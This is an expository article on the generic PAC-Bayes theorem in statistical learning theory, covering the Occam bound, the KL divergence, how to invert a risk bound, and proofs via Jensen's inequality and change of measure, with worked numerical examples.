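# The generic PAC-Bayes theorem: its statement, its proof steps and the bounds that follow from it

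## The setting: predicting from a sample with a distribution over predictors

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that put an upper limit on the average error a randomised predictor will make on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's error on the training data and on how far the learner's distribution over predictors is from one fixed in advance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learnability. "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions in them, although the bounds do not require Bayesian inference. Many of these bounds are special cases of a theorem that Germain and colleagues published in 2009. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) calls it the generic PAC-Bayes theorem.

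### Risk, and what a bound asserts

The learner receives a sample S of N examples. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct output, drawn from an unknown distribution D. A predictor h maps inputs to outputs, and a loss function assigns each prediction a number between 0 and 1. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A loss can also treat some errors as worse than others. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the example of a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. Dividing both figures by 3,000,000 puts them between 0 and 1. Squared error has no upper limit in general, and *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) caps such losses at a chosen threshold.

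The true risk R_D(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from D. The empirical risk R_S(h) is the average loss of h on the N examples in S. The learner can compute R_S(h), but the quantity of interest is R_D(h).

The i.i.d. assumption connects the two. Under it, the examples in S are independent draws from D, and future examples come from the same D. If either condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the model and gives the example of rain forecasts, where consecutive days are not independent but well-separated days come close. D can also change, as in Seldin's example of training a language model on *The Wall Street Journal* and applying it to Twitter.

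Take a predictor h fixed before anyone draws the sample. Its losses on the N examples are then independent random variables with mean R_D(h), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, gives with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample

R_D(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( log(1/δ) / (2N) ).

Logarithms are natural, and δ is a failure probability chosen by the user, such as 0.05. In Langford's weather example, the rule "it never rains" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ = 0.1, the two-sided version of the inequality puts the rule's true risk between 0.26 and 0.50, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows this to between 0.30 and 0.47.

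In the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample", the random quantity is R_S(h), which changes from one sample to the next, while R_D(h) is fixed. The samples on which R_S(h) is below R_D(h) by more than the square-root term have total probability at most δ. This does not mean that, given 38 errors, the true risk lies in the interval with probability 90%, which would require a probability distribution over R_D(h). Once the sample is drawn, the inequality is either true or false, and we cannot tell which from the data, because very unlikely samples can occur, just as a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. The bound also does not guarantee that learning will succeed. If every predictor does badly on S, the bound is correct but useless.

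### Choosing a predictor after seeing the data

A learner normally chooses h after looking at S, picking a predictor that did well there, and the inequality above gives no guarantee for a predictor chosen this way. Seldin compares the situation to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. Each shot is fair evidence about the archer who took it, but with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an extreme case because its empirical risk is zero on practically any sample, whatever its true risk.

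One solution is to hold back part of the data as a test set. The chosen predictor is independent of the held-back examples, so the inequality applies to them. But those examples cannot be used for training, and Langford points out that for some natural learning problems, training on them would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0.

The alternative is to prove an inequality for all predictors at once, so that it holds for whichever one the learner ends up choosing. When there are countably many predictors, the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Before seeing S, give each predictor h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. Then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each h with failure probability δP(h) in place of δ. The failure probabilities sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,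 for every h simultaneously,

R_D(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2N) ).

This is the Occam bound. The name fits because predictors with shorter descriptions can get tighter bounds. A predictor that takes k bits to write down, in a code fixed beforehand, can have weight 2^(−k), which makes log(1/P(h)) equal to k log 2. With equal weights on a million predictors, log(1/P(h)) is only 13.8, since it grows with the logarithm of their number. In the weather example, if the 100 days are training data and the forecaster gave "it never rains" a weight of 0.1 before looking at them, the interval widens from 0.26–0.50 to 0.22–0.54.

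The weights encode a guess about which predictors will do well, but the proof doesn't assume that the guess is right. If a forecaster puts the weight on predictors that do badly, the bound is larger but still valid.

Langford also shows that nobody can improve the Occam bound much using only N, δ, P(h) and the training error. For any values of these, there is a learning problem on which some predictor's true risk reaches the exact binomial form of the bound with probability at least δ − δ², where δ is the permitted failure rate. On other problems the bound is loose. If all the predictors were the same function, for example, the inequality for a single predictor would be enough, but the union bound would still add a separate failure probability for each one. Models with real-valued parameters, such as linear classifiers and neural networks, contain many nearly identical predictors. With a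 continuous distribution over these predictors, the Occam bound is infinite, because each predictor has probability zero and log(1/P(h)) is therefore infinite.

### Prior, posterior and Gibbs predictor

PAC-Bayes handles continuous families of predictors by letting the learner return a distribution Q over them instead of the single predictor the Occam bound requires. For each new input, the Gibbs predictor for Q draws a fresh h from Q and outputs h's prediction. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, stresses that the draws for different test inputs are independent, and distinguishes the Gibbs predictor from two deterministic predictors, one that takes the sign of the average real-valued output under Q and one that takes a weighted majority vote.

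The Gibbs predictor has risk p = R_D(Q), the Q-average of R_D(h), and empirical risk q = R_S(Q), the Q-average of R_S(h). Basic PAC-Bayes bounds limit p in terms of q. This restricts their use, because practitioners seldom deploy a randomised predictor. McAllester notes that for linear classifiers the rule used at test time is the one at the mean of Q, and a bound on p does not automatically bound the risk of that rule. But Seldin points out that randomising has an advantage when two predictors do equally well on S, because the learner can split Q between them and avoid a choice that the data do not support.

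The prior P is a distribution over the same predictors, fixed without looking at S. It plays the role that the weights played in the Occam bound. In Bayesian inference, a prior is part of a joint model of rules and data, and the conclusions are only as good as that model. PAC-Bayes assumes no relation between P and D, which is why Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks. In Seeger's account, Bayesian modelling assumptions go into building the classifier and its bound, but the bound holds under the i.i.d. assumption alone. P is a tool for the analysis, and the user chooses it in the hope of getting a small bound.

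The posterior Q can be any distribution over predictors, and the learner may choose it after seeing S. For example, the learner can use Bayes' rule, or train a neural network by gradient descent and then center a Gaussian on the final weights.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence in three cases

With a distribution in place of a single predictor, something has to replace log(1/P(h)). The replacement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P,

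KL(Q||P) = the average over h drawn from Q of log( Q(h) / P(h) ),

with densities in place of probabilities when the family is continuous. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution. If Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has probability zero under P, the divergence is infinite.

Suppose first that the family is countable and Q puts all its mass on one predictor h. The average then has a single term, with Q(h) = 1, so KL(Q||P) = log(1/P(h)), which is the term in the Occam bound.

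Let U be a set of predictors, and let Q be the prior P restricted to U and rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio Q(h)/P(h) equals 1/P(U) everywhere on U, so KL(Q||P) = log(1/P(U)). If P is uniform over M predictors and U contains K of them, Q is uniform on U and the divergence is log(M/K). With 1,000 predictors, the divergence is log 1000, about 6.9, if Q puts all its weight on the single best one, and log 10, about 2.3, if Q is spread evenly over the best hundred. The formula log(1/P(U)) also holds for continuous families, where a region U can have positive prior probability even though no individual predictor does.

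For the Gaussian case, let each predictor have a parameter vector w. Let P be the Gaussian centred at 0 with unit variance in every direction, and let Q be the same Gaussian moved to the centre θ. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

log( Q(w)/P(w) ) = ½‖w‖² − ½‖w − θ‖² = w·θ − ½‖θ‖².

Under Q the mean of w is θ, so the average is ‖θ‖² − ½‖θ‖² = ½‖θ‖². For any two unit-variance Gaussians, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. The number of parameters affects the divergence only through that distance. If the centres are 3 apart, the divergence is 4.5 in ten dimensions or in ten million. Shrinking Q to a single point would make the divergence infinite, so the learner has to keep some randomness.

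McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, put this divergence where the Occam bound has log(1/P(h)). With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for every posterior Q at once,

p ≤ q + √( (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + log N + 2) / (2N − 1) ).

For a point mass, McAllester's bound is close but not equal to the Occam bound. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and P(h) = 0.1, the Occam bound adds 0.051 to the empirical risk and McAllester's adds 0.084. McAllester's is larger mostly because of log N, but it covers every distribution over an arbitrary family, countable or not. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, therefore presents PAC-Bayes as a generalisation of the union bound.

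### The bounds before 2009

This work began with Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. According to Shawe-Taylor's later summary in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, their bound depended on the volume of a ball that fits inside the set of parameters consistent with the sample. McAllester (1998), *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, gave the Occam bound and a theorem for posteriors formed by restricting the prior. A journal article with the same title followed in 1999, and McAllester's 2003 paper extended the result to arbitrary posteriors. In 2001 Langford and Seeger tightened the bound by measuring the gap between q and p with the divergence between two coin flips instead of the plain difference, and in 2002 Seeger simplified the proof. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) halved the logarithmic dependence on N, and Catoni's 2007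 monograph added a family of bounds with an adjustable parameter. Each result had its own proof, but the proofs were more alike than they looked. In 2003 McAllester obtained the central inequality between averages under Q and under P by solving a constrained maximisation problem. In 2005 Langford obtained an inequality of the same form by constructing an auxiliary distribution and using the fact that a divergence is never negative. According to Foong and colleagues, the 2009 theorem made this shared structure explicit and left only one convex function to choose.

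## What the theorem says and how to read a risk bound off it

The generic theorem gives an upper bound on Δ(q, p), where q is the empirical risk R_S(Q) of the Gibbs predictor, p is its true risk R_D(Q), and Δ is a function the user chooses to measure the gap between them. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) calls Δ a comparator. To bound p, the user computes the right-hand side of the inequality and then finds the largest p for which Δ(q, p) does not exceed it.

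### The statement and its moment term

Fix a prior P, a failure probability δ between 0 and 1, and a convex function Δ on pairs of numbers in [0, 1]. Convex means that the value of Δ at an average of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S, every posterior Q satisfies

Δ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)) ≤ (1/N) [ KL(Q||P) + log( I_Δ(N) / δ ) ],

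where

I_Δ(N) = sup over r in [0, 1] of Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(N, k) r^k (1 − r)^(N−k) exp( N Δ(k/N, r) ).

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N, and "sup", short for supremum, is the largest value an expression takes or approaches.

KL(Q||P) grows as Q moves away from the prior, and log(1/δ) grows slowly as the user asks for more confidence. The moment term I_Δ(N) measures how large the penalty gets by chance alone. If a single predictor has true risk r under the zero-one loss, the number k of errors it makes on N examples follows the binomial distribution, so C(N, k) r^k (1 − r)^(N−k) is the probability of exactly k errors. With k errors, the empirical risk is k/N and the penalty is Δ(k/N, r). The sum in I_Δ(N) is therefore the average of exp(NΔ) over samples, and the supremum gives the largest value of this average over all true risks r.

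For a small example, let N = 2 and Δ(q, p) = 2(q − p)². A predictor with r = 1/2 makes zero, one or two errors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The penalties are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the average of exp(2Δ) is 1.86. For r = 0.2 the average is 1.73, and for r = 0 it is 1, because a perfect predictor's observed error rate always equals r. The maximum is at r = 1/2, so I_Δ(2) = 1.86.

The moment term also stops the user from improving the bound by multiplying Δ by a large constant. Take the binary kl,

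kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities q and p. Maurer showed that its moment term lies between √N and 2√N. If doubling the function left that term unchanged, the limit on kl would be half as large. But a predictor with true risk r errs on every example with probability r^N, and on such a sample exp(2N kl(1, r)) equals r^(−2N). The product, r^(−N), grows without limit as r approaches 0, so the moment term of 2kl is infinite and the inequality is empty.

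R_D(Q) is the only quantity in the theorem that the user cannot compute or estimate. I_Δ(N) depends only on N and Δ, so the user can compute it before seeing any data. R_S(Q) and KL(Q||P) can be computed or estimated once the learner has chosen Q. Finding the supremum in I_Δ(N) may require a numerical search. Foong and colleagues evaluated it on a grid of values of r spaced 10^(−5) apart. They note that this makes the bound approximate, because the largest value on a grid can be smaller than the supremum, but they judged the error negligible.

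### The 2009 and 2016 versions

The original theorem, which Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009) published in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, has a different term inside the logarithm:

Δ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)) ≤ (1/N) [ KL(Q||P) + log( (1/δ) E_{S′} E_{h∼P} exp( N Δ(R_{S′}(h), R_D(h)) ) ) ].

E stands for an expectation, and S′ is a hypothetical second sample of N examples from D. This expectation depends on D, which is unknown. With the squared penalty and N = 2, the expectation is 1 if every predictor under P is perfect and 1.86 if every one has a true risk of 1/2. To get a usable bound from the 2009 version, the user must find an upper limit on the expectation for each new Δ.

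In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (2016), Bégin, Germain and colleagues put that upper limit into the theorem by replacing the average over predictors, each with its own unknown true risk, with the supremum over r. The result can never be tighter than the 2009 inequality, because a supremum is at least as large as an average, but it does not refer to D. For the zero-one loss and Δ = kl, the binomial average is the same for every r strictly between 0 and 1, so taking the supremum usually does not loosen the bound.

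Both forms are still in use. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2009 theorem, keeping the expectation but replacing NΔ with an arbitrary function φ(h, S) of a predictor and a sample. The resulting inequality bounds the Q-average of φ and does not require convexity. Convexity is needed when φ is NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h)) and the user wants a statement about the two averaged risks.

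The 2016 version has one more parameter, a positive number m′ that takes the place of N both in front of the bracket and in the exponent:

Δ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)) ≤ (1/m′) [ KL(Q||P) + log( I_Δ(N, m′) / δ ) ],

where I_Δ(N, m′) is the same supremum with exp(m′Δ(k/N, r)) in place of exp(NΔ(k/N, r)). Changing m′ alters the weight of the KL term relative to the moment term. In *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015), the authors credit this observation to Lever and co-authors and add that a good choice can tighten the bound when the two terms differ greatly in size. In their own experiments, Bégin and colleagues found m′ = N close to the best choice.

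The parameter adds no generality, however. Define a new penalty function Δ* = (m′/N)Δ, which is convex because Δ is. Then NΔ* = m′Δ, so I_{Δ*}(N) is equal to I_Δ(N, m′). Applying the simpler theorem to Δ* gives

(m′/N) Δ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)) ≤ (1/N) [ KL(Q||P) + log( I_Δ(N, m′) / δ ) ],

and multiplying both sides by N/m′ recovers the version with m′. At N = 1,000, for example, setting m′ = 500 amounts to halving Δ. Foong and colleagues therefore drop the parameter and let Δ range over all convex functions.

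### From a limit on Δ to a limit on the risk

Write c for the right-hand side of the theorem. Once the learner has a sample and a posterior, q and c are known numbers, and the inequality Δ(q, p) ≤ c rules out some values of p. The upper bound on the true risk is the largest value that remains:

p̄ = sup { p in [0, 1] : Δ(q, p) ≤ c }.

This step is called inversion, and it does not increase the probability that the bound fails. On any sample for which the theorem's inequality holds, the true risk is in the set, so it cannot exceed p̄. If no p satisfies the inequality, the sample must be one for which the theorem's inequality fails, and Foong and colleagues then set p̄ to 1.

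Because Δ is convex, the values of p that satisfy the inequality form an interval. Whether its lower end is informative depends on the shape of Δ. The binary kl is zero at p = q and rises on both sides, so for q strictly between 0 and 1 it gives both a lower and an upper limit on the true risk. Both limits hold on the same samples, so δ need not be split between them. In 2015 Germain and colleagues worked an example with N = 1,000, KL(Q||P) = 5, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.30, and obtained the interval from 0.233 to 0.373. The difference Δ(q, p) = p − q increases with p throughout, so every p below q satisfies the inequality and the bound gives only the upper limit q + c. When q = 0, the binary kl also gives only an upper limit, because it reduces to −log(1 − p), and inversion gives p̄ = 1 − e^(−c).

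A user who wants only an upper limit can assume that Δ(q, p) never decreases as p grows. Foong and colleagues prove this by replacing Δ with

Δ′(q, p) = the smallest value of Δ(q, p′) over all p′ ≥ p.

The new function Δ′ is still convex and never decreases in p. It is never larger than Δ, so its moment term is no larger either, and c stays the same or falls. For a given c, Δ and Δ′ allow the same largest p, because Δ(q, p′) exceeds c for every p′ beyond that point. The upper bound from Δ′ is therefore at least as good as the one from Δ.

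Applying the construction to the binary kl gives a function that is zero for p ≤ q and equal to kl(q, p) for p > q. This removes the lower limit but does not improve the upper limit, because the moment term stays the same. As r approaches 1, every error count k below N falls where the function is unchanged, and k = N still contributes close to 1.

### A worked inversion

Suppose that N = 1,000, the Gibbs predictor has empirical risk q = 0.05, KL(Q||P) = 20 and δ = 0.05. With Δ = kl and Maurer's upper limit 2√N = 63.2 for the moment term, the right-hand side is

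c = (20 + log(63.2/0.05)) / 1000 = (20 + 7.14) / 1000 = 0.02714.

Of this, the divergence contributes 0.0200, the moment term 0.0041 and log(1/δ) 0.0030.

We solve kl(0.05, p) = 0.02714 for p by bisection, since no formula gives the solution and kl(0.05, p) increases with p above q = 0.05. Bisection starts with one value of p that satisfies the inequality and one that violates it, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the solution. Here the starting values are p = 0.05, where kl = 0, and p = 0.25, where kl = 0.144, above the limit of 0.02714.

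| Trial p | kl(0.05, p) | Compared with 0.02714 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05073 | too large |
| 0.10 | 0.01671 | allowed |
| 0.125 | 0.03231 | too large |
| 0.1125 | 0.02410 | allowed |
| 0.11875 | 0.02811 | too large |
| 0.115625 | 0.02609 | allowed |
| 0.1171875 | 0.02709 | allowed |

Three more halvings put the crossing between 0.1172 and 0.1174, so the true risk of the Gibbs predictor is at most about 11.7%, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample. Using the upper end of the last bracket ensures that numerical error cannot make the bound too small. The same search below q gives a lower limit of about 1.4%.

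Replacing 2√N with the exact moment term, about 40.3 at this sample size, lowers the upper limit only from 11.73% to 11.66%. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 also has a small effect, raising the limit to 12.3%. The divergence matters more, since the limit would be 8.0% if the posterior equalled the prior and had the same empirical risk.

These limits apply to the randomised predictor. In binary classification, doubling them bounds the risk of the majority vote under Q. Whenever the vote is wrong, predictors holding at least half of Q's weight are wrong, so the vote's true risk is at most 2p, or about 23.5% in this example. The doubled bound can be very loose. The 2015 article by Germain and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which predictors holding slightly less than half of the weight are wrong on every example. The randomised predictor then has a risk near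 1/2, although the majority vote is never wrong.

### What has to hold

The theorem assumes that the data are i.i.d. Foong and colleagues warn that this assumption is probably unrealistic in applications such as health care, where people most want a guarantee.

Losses must lie between 0 and 1. The 2009 and 2016 versions covered binary classification, where the number of errors is exactly binomial. Maurer's lemma shows that the binomial average is still an upper limit for other losses in [0, 1], and the 2015 article and Foong and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to all such losses. Hellström and Guedj point out that any bounded loss can be shifted and rescaled to fit, but the resulting bound can be useless in the original units. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, a limit of 11.7% on the scaled loss means an average cost of up to about 352,000 kroner per decision, while calling the fire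 brigade every time never costs more than 2,000.

The user must also fix P, Δ and δ without looking at S. P must be fixed for the same reason as the weights in the Occam bound. For Δ, each penalty function has its own set of samples on which the bound fails, with probability up to δ, so choosing the function that gives the smallest bound on S could raise the overall failure probability above δ. By the union bound, a user who wants to try ten functions can run each with δ/10, which adds log(10)/N, or 0.0023 when N = 1,000, to every right-hand side.

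Q is free of any such restriction, although the inequality is empty when KL(Q||P) is infinite.

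## The steps that hold for every sample: Jensen's inequality and change of measure

The proof that Bégin and colleagues gave for the generic theorem consists of four inequalities: Jensen's inequality, change of measure, Markov's inequality and a supremum over the possible true risks. The first two hold for every sample S and every posterior Q, however the learner arrived at Q. They do not use the i.i.d. assumption, and they would hold even if the prior P depended on S. Probability over samples enters only with Markov's inequality. In the first two steps, S is fixed, and E_Q and E_P are averages over predictors h drawn from Q and from P, respectively.

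### Jensen's inequality: from average risks to the average penalty

The theorem limits Δ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)), the penalty at two averages. What we know about the data concerns individual predictors. For a fixed h, the number of errors on the sample is binomial, but nothing so simple describes R_S(Q), because Q may itself depend on S. The first step therefore replaces the penalty at the average risks with the average of the individual penalties. For a convex Δ, Jensen's inequality gives

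Δ(E_Q[R_S(h)], E_Q[R_D(h)]) ≤ E_Q[Δ(R_S(h), R_D(h))].

Suppose Q puts half its weight on predictor A, with empirical risk 0.10 and true risk 0.20, and half on predictor B, with empirical risk 0.30 and true risk 0.25. The Gibbs predictor then has empirical risk q = 0.20 and true risk p = 0.225. With Δ(q, p) = 2(q − p)², the individual penalties are 0.020 and 0.005, which average 0.0125, while the penalty at the average risks is only 0.00125. The average penalty is larger because A's empirical risk is too low and B's is too high, and these errors partly cancel when we average the risks before squaring but not when we square first. With the binary kl, the average penalty is 0.0215 and the penalty at the average risks is 0.0018.

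Δ must be jointly convex in its two arguments. Each predictor corresponds to a point (R_S(h), R_D(h)) in the unit square, and averaging over Q moves both coordinates at once, so Δ must be convex along slanted lines as well as horizontal and vertical ones. The ratio Δ(q, p) = p/q, for example, is linear in p when q is fixed and convex in q when p is fixed, but it is not jointly convex. Two equally weighted predictors at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.8) have ratios 1 and 2, which average 1.5, while the ratio at their average risks is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. Jensen's inequality therefore fails, and an upper bound on the average ratio need not hold for the ratio at the average risks.

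The squared penalty is jointly convex because it is a convex function of the linear quantity q − p. For the binary kl, we can check second derivatives. The term q log(q/p) has second derivative 1/q in q and q/p² in p, and its mixed derivative is −1/p. The first two are positive and their product equals the square of the third, so the term is jointly convex. The same calculation works for the term in 1 − q and 1 − p, and a sum of convex functions is convex. *On Bayesian Bounds* (Banerjee, 2006) instead uses the general fact that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is jointly convex in its two distributions.

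The binary kl is infinite at some edges of the square, for example when p = 0 and q > 0. Foong and colleagues state the theorem so that it covers such functions. They require Δ to be proper, meaning finite somewhere and never −∞. They also require it to be lower semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a path to that point.

Jensen's inequality is an equality when Q is a point mass, when all predictors under Q have the same pair of risks, or when Δ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the region that the risk pairs span. The difference p − q is affine everywhere, so it gives equality for every Q. The squared penalty gives equality if every predictor has the same gap between its risks. With A at (0.10, 0.20) and B at (0.30, 0.40), the squared penalty is 0.02 at A, at B and at the average risks. The inequality is strict for the binary kl on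 this pair, because its value at the average risks is 0.0257 and the average of its values at A and B is 0.0291.

### Change of measure: from an average under Q to an average under P

The right-hand side is now an average under Q, and Q can depend on the sample in ways that are too complicated to analyse. The second step replaces it with an average under P. For any function φ of a predictor,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log E_P[exp φ(h)].

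For a finite set of predictors, the proof takes three lines. Assume that Q(h) = 0 wherever P(h) = 0, and let the sums run over the predictors with Q(h) > 0:

E_Q[φ(h)] = Σ Q(h) log( (Q(h)/P(h)) · (P(h)/Q(h)) · exp φ(h) )

= KL(Q||P) + Σ Q(h) log( (P(h)/Q(h)) · exp φ(h) )

≤ KL(Q||P) + log Σ Q(h) · (P(h)/Q(h)) · exp φ(h).

The first line multiplies and divides by the same ratio, and the second separates out the divergence. The third applies Jensen's inequality to the logarithm, which is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. In the last sum, Q(h) cancels and leaves P(h) exp φ(h). Adding the predictors to which Q gives zero weight cannot decrease the sum, and the total is E_P[exp φ(h)]. Germain and colleagues noted in 2015 that this addition changes nothing if P and Q have the same support, meaning that they give positive weight to the same predictors.

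The first pair, A at (0.10, 0.20) and B at (0.30, 0.25), gives a numerical example of the inequality. Let N = 100, let φ be N times the squared penalty, and let P weight A and B equally. Then φ is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and log E_P[exp φ] = log((e² + e^0.5)/2) = 1.508.

| Weight of A under Q | Average of φ under Q | Divergence of Q from P | Right-hand side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 2.201 | 1.701 |
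| 0.5 | 1.250 | 0 | 1.508 | 0.258 |
| 0.818 | 1.726 | 0.218 | 1.726 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.693 | 2.201 | 0.201 |

### When the two sides are equal

The weight 0.818 in the table comes from the distribution proportional to P(h) exp φ(h). Call it Q*, so that

Q*(h) = P(h) exp φ(h) / E_P[exp φ].

Substituting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives an exact formula for the gap:

KL(Q||P) + log E_P[exp φ] − E_Q[φ] = KL(Q||Q*).

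A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the formula gives a second proof of the inequality and shows that equality holds only at Q = Q*. Alquier proves the general version this way. *Information from coincidences* (2026) calls the gap a "misspecification penalty" and uses it to explain why realistic losses fall far below worst-case bounds.

When φ = NΔ, Q* favours the predictors whose empirical and true risks differ most. A learner cannot compute Q* because Q* depends on the true risks. A learner that overfits may still move towards Q*, since some predictors have very low empirical risk by chance. The Gibbs posterior, which minimises certain PAC-Bayes bounds, has a similar exponential form but depends only on P and the empirical risks.

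We can also fix P and Q and vary φ. With φ = log(Q/P), the average of exp φ under P is 1 and the average of φ under Q is KL(Q||P), so the two sides are again equal. Banerjee concludes that the inequality cannot be improved in general, because some choice of φ, P and Q would violate any stronger version. A better bound may still exist for a particular φ, and other divergences lead to different inequalities.

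### The general version and its names

For a continuous family, densities replace the weights, and the inequality requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every set of predictors with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The function φ must be measurable so that its averages are well defined. Alquier states the result for bounded φ. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) requires only that E_P[exp φ] be finite. If it is infinite, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite and the bound is trivial.

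The wider version matters for the binary kl because the kl is unbounded. If a predictor makes one error on the sample, its penalty grows without limit as its true risk approaches 0. Alquier's version covers the squared penalty, since a convex function that is finite on the whole unit square is bounded there.

The same result has several names because it turned up in several fields. Since the inequality holds for every Q and Q* attains equality,

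log E_P[exp φ] = sup over Q of { E_Q[φ] − KL(Q||P) }.

Most PAC-Bayes papers call this the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula. Alquier credits Kullback with the finite case and Donsker and Varadhan with the general case. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms* (Sucker and Ochs, 2022) dates the general case to 1975. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) calls the formula Gibbs' variational principle, after a 1902 theorem, and describes it as the dual of Donsker and Varadhan's result.

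The name "Fenchel's inequality" comes from convex analysis. The conjugate f* of a convex function f is defined by

f*(y) = sup over x of { ⟨x, y⟩ − f(x) },

where ⟨x, y⟩ is an inner product. It follows at once that ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ f(x) + f*(y), which is Fenchel's inequality. Banerjee takes f(φ) = log E_P[exp φ], which is convex in φ, and uses E_Q[φ] as the inner product. The conjugate is then KL(Q||P), and Fenchel's inequality becomes the change of measure inequality. Banerjee's own name for it is the compression lemma, because it also follows from a fact about codes: a code designed for some other distribution gives longer messages on average than one designed for Q.

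Banerjee also applies the lemma to a problem with no random sample at all. A forecaster starts with a prior P over predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to the next outcome in a sequence. The forecaster predicts with their weighted average and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Let φ(h) be minus the total loss of h. Then −log E_P[exp φ] is exactly the forecaster's total loss, and rearranging the inequality gives

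total loss of the forecaster ≤ Q-average of the predictors' total losses + KL(Q||P).

This holds for every sequence, even an adversarial one, with no failure probability. PAC-Bayes needs a failure probability because its φ contains the unknown true risks.

### What is left: a divergence and the quantity X_P(S)

Multiplying Jensen's inequality by N and applying the change of measure with φ(h) = NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h)) gives

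NΔ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)) ≤ E_Q[NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h))] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log X_P(S),

where

X_P(S) = E_P[exp(NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h)))].

In the example with equal weights under Q, X_P(S) is 4.52 and the three quantities are 0.125, 1.250 and 1.508, so Jensen's inequality accounts for most of the looseness there.

The divergence on the right-hand side depends on Q, and the user can compute or estimate it. The user cannot compute X_P(S), because it contains the true risk of every predictor under P, but it does not involve Q, so once S is drawn it is the same number for all posteriors. If the penalty is never negative, X_P(S) is at least 1. It is close to 1 when nearly all predictors under P have penalties much smaller than 1/N and the rest contribute little to the average. It is large when enough of the prior's weight lies on predictors whose two risks differ substantially. Any upper bound on X_P(S) for a given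 sample bounds the penalty for every posterior on that sample, and Markov's inequality gives one that fails with probability at most δ.

*Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) uses the same division outside classification, to study an estimator for count data. There too, the lemma reduces a uniform bound to controlling a divergence and a Laplace transform, which is an average of an exponential like the one in X_P(S). When that average can be controlled only for small multiples of the quantity in the exponent, improving one term can make the other worse.

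### How this replaces the union bound

The union bound gives each predictor's bad event its own share of δ, which cannot work for uncountably many predictors. After the change of measure, the only bad event to control is that X_P(S) is too large. The key point, according to Seldin, is that the inequality relates every posterior to one prior without using probability, so the probabilistic argument has to deal with only one random quantity.

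For a countable family, the connection with the Occam bound is easy to see. X_P(S) is then a sum of positive terms, P(h) exp φ(h), so it is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives, for every h,

φ(h) ≤ log(1/P(h)) + log X_P(S).

This is the change of measure inequality for a point mass, with the same complexity term as in the Occam bound. In a continuous family, a region U with positive prior probability replaces the single predictor. If Q is the prior restricted to U, the average of φ over U is at most log(1/P(U)) + log X_P(S). If this average is large, X_P(S) must also be large, by an amount that depends on P(U).

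Seldin describes change of measure as tighter than the union bound. Its advantage is clearest when Q is spread out. If all the predictors are copies of one function, where the union bound is wasteful, a learner who keeps Q = P has a divergence of zero, and X_P(S) is the same as if there were only one predictor. More generally, for a countable family,

KL(Q||P) = E_Q[log(1/P(h))] − H(Q),

where H(Q), the entropy of Q, is the Q-average of log(1/Q(h)). The first term is the average Occam cost, and Seldin calls the entropy a "bonus" for avoiding unnecessary selection. A point mass has zero entropy and gets no bonus. For a point mass the kl version of the Occam bound is in fact slightly tighter, because the PAC-Bayes bound also contains the term log(2√N)/N.

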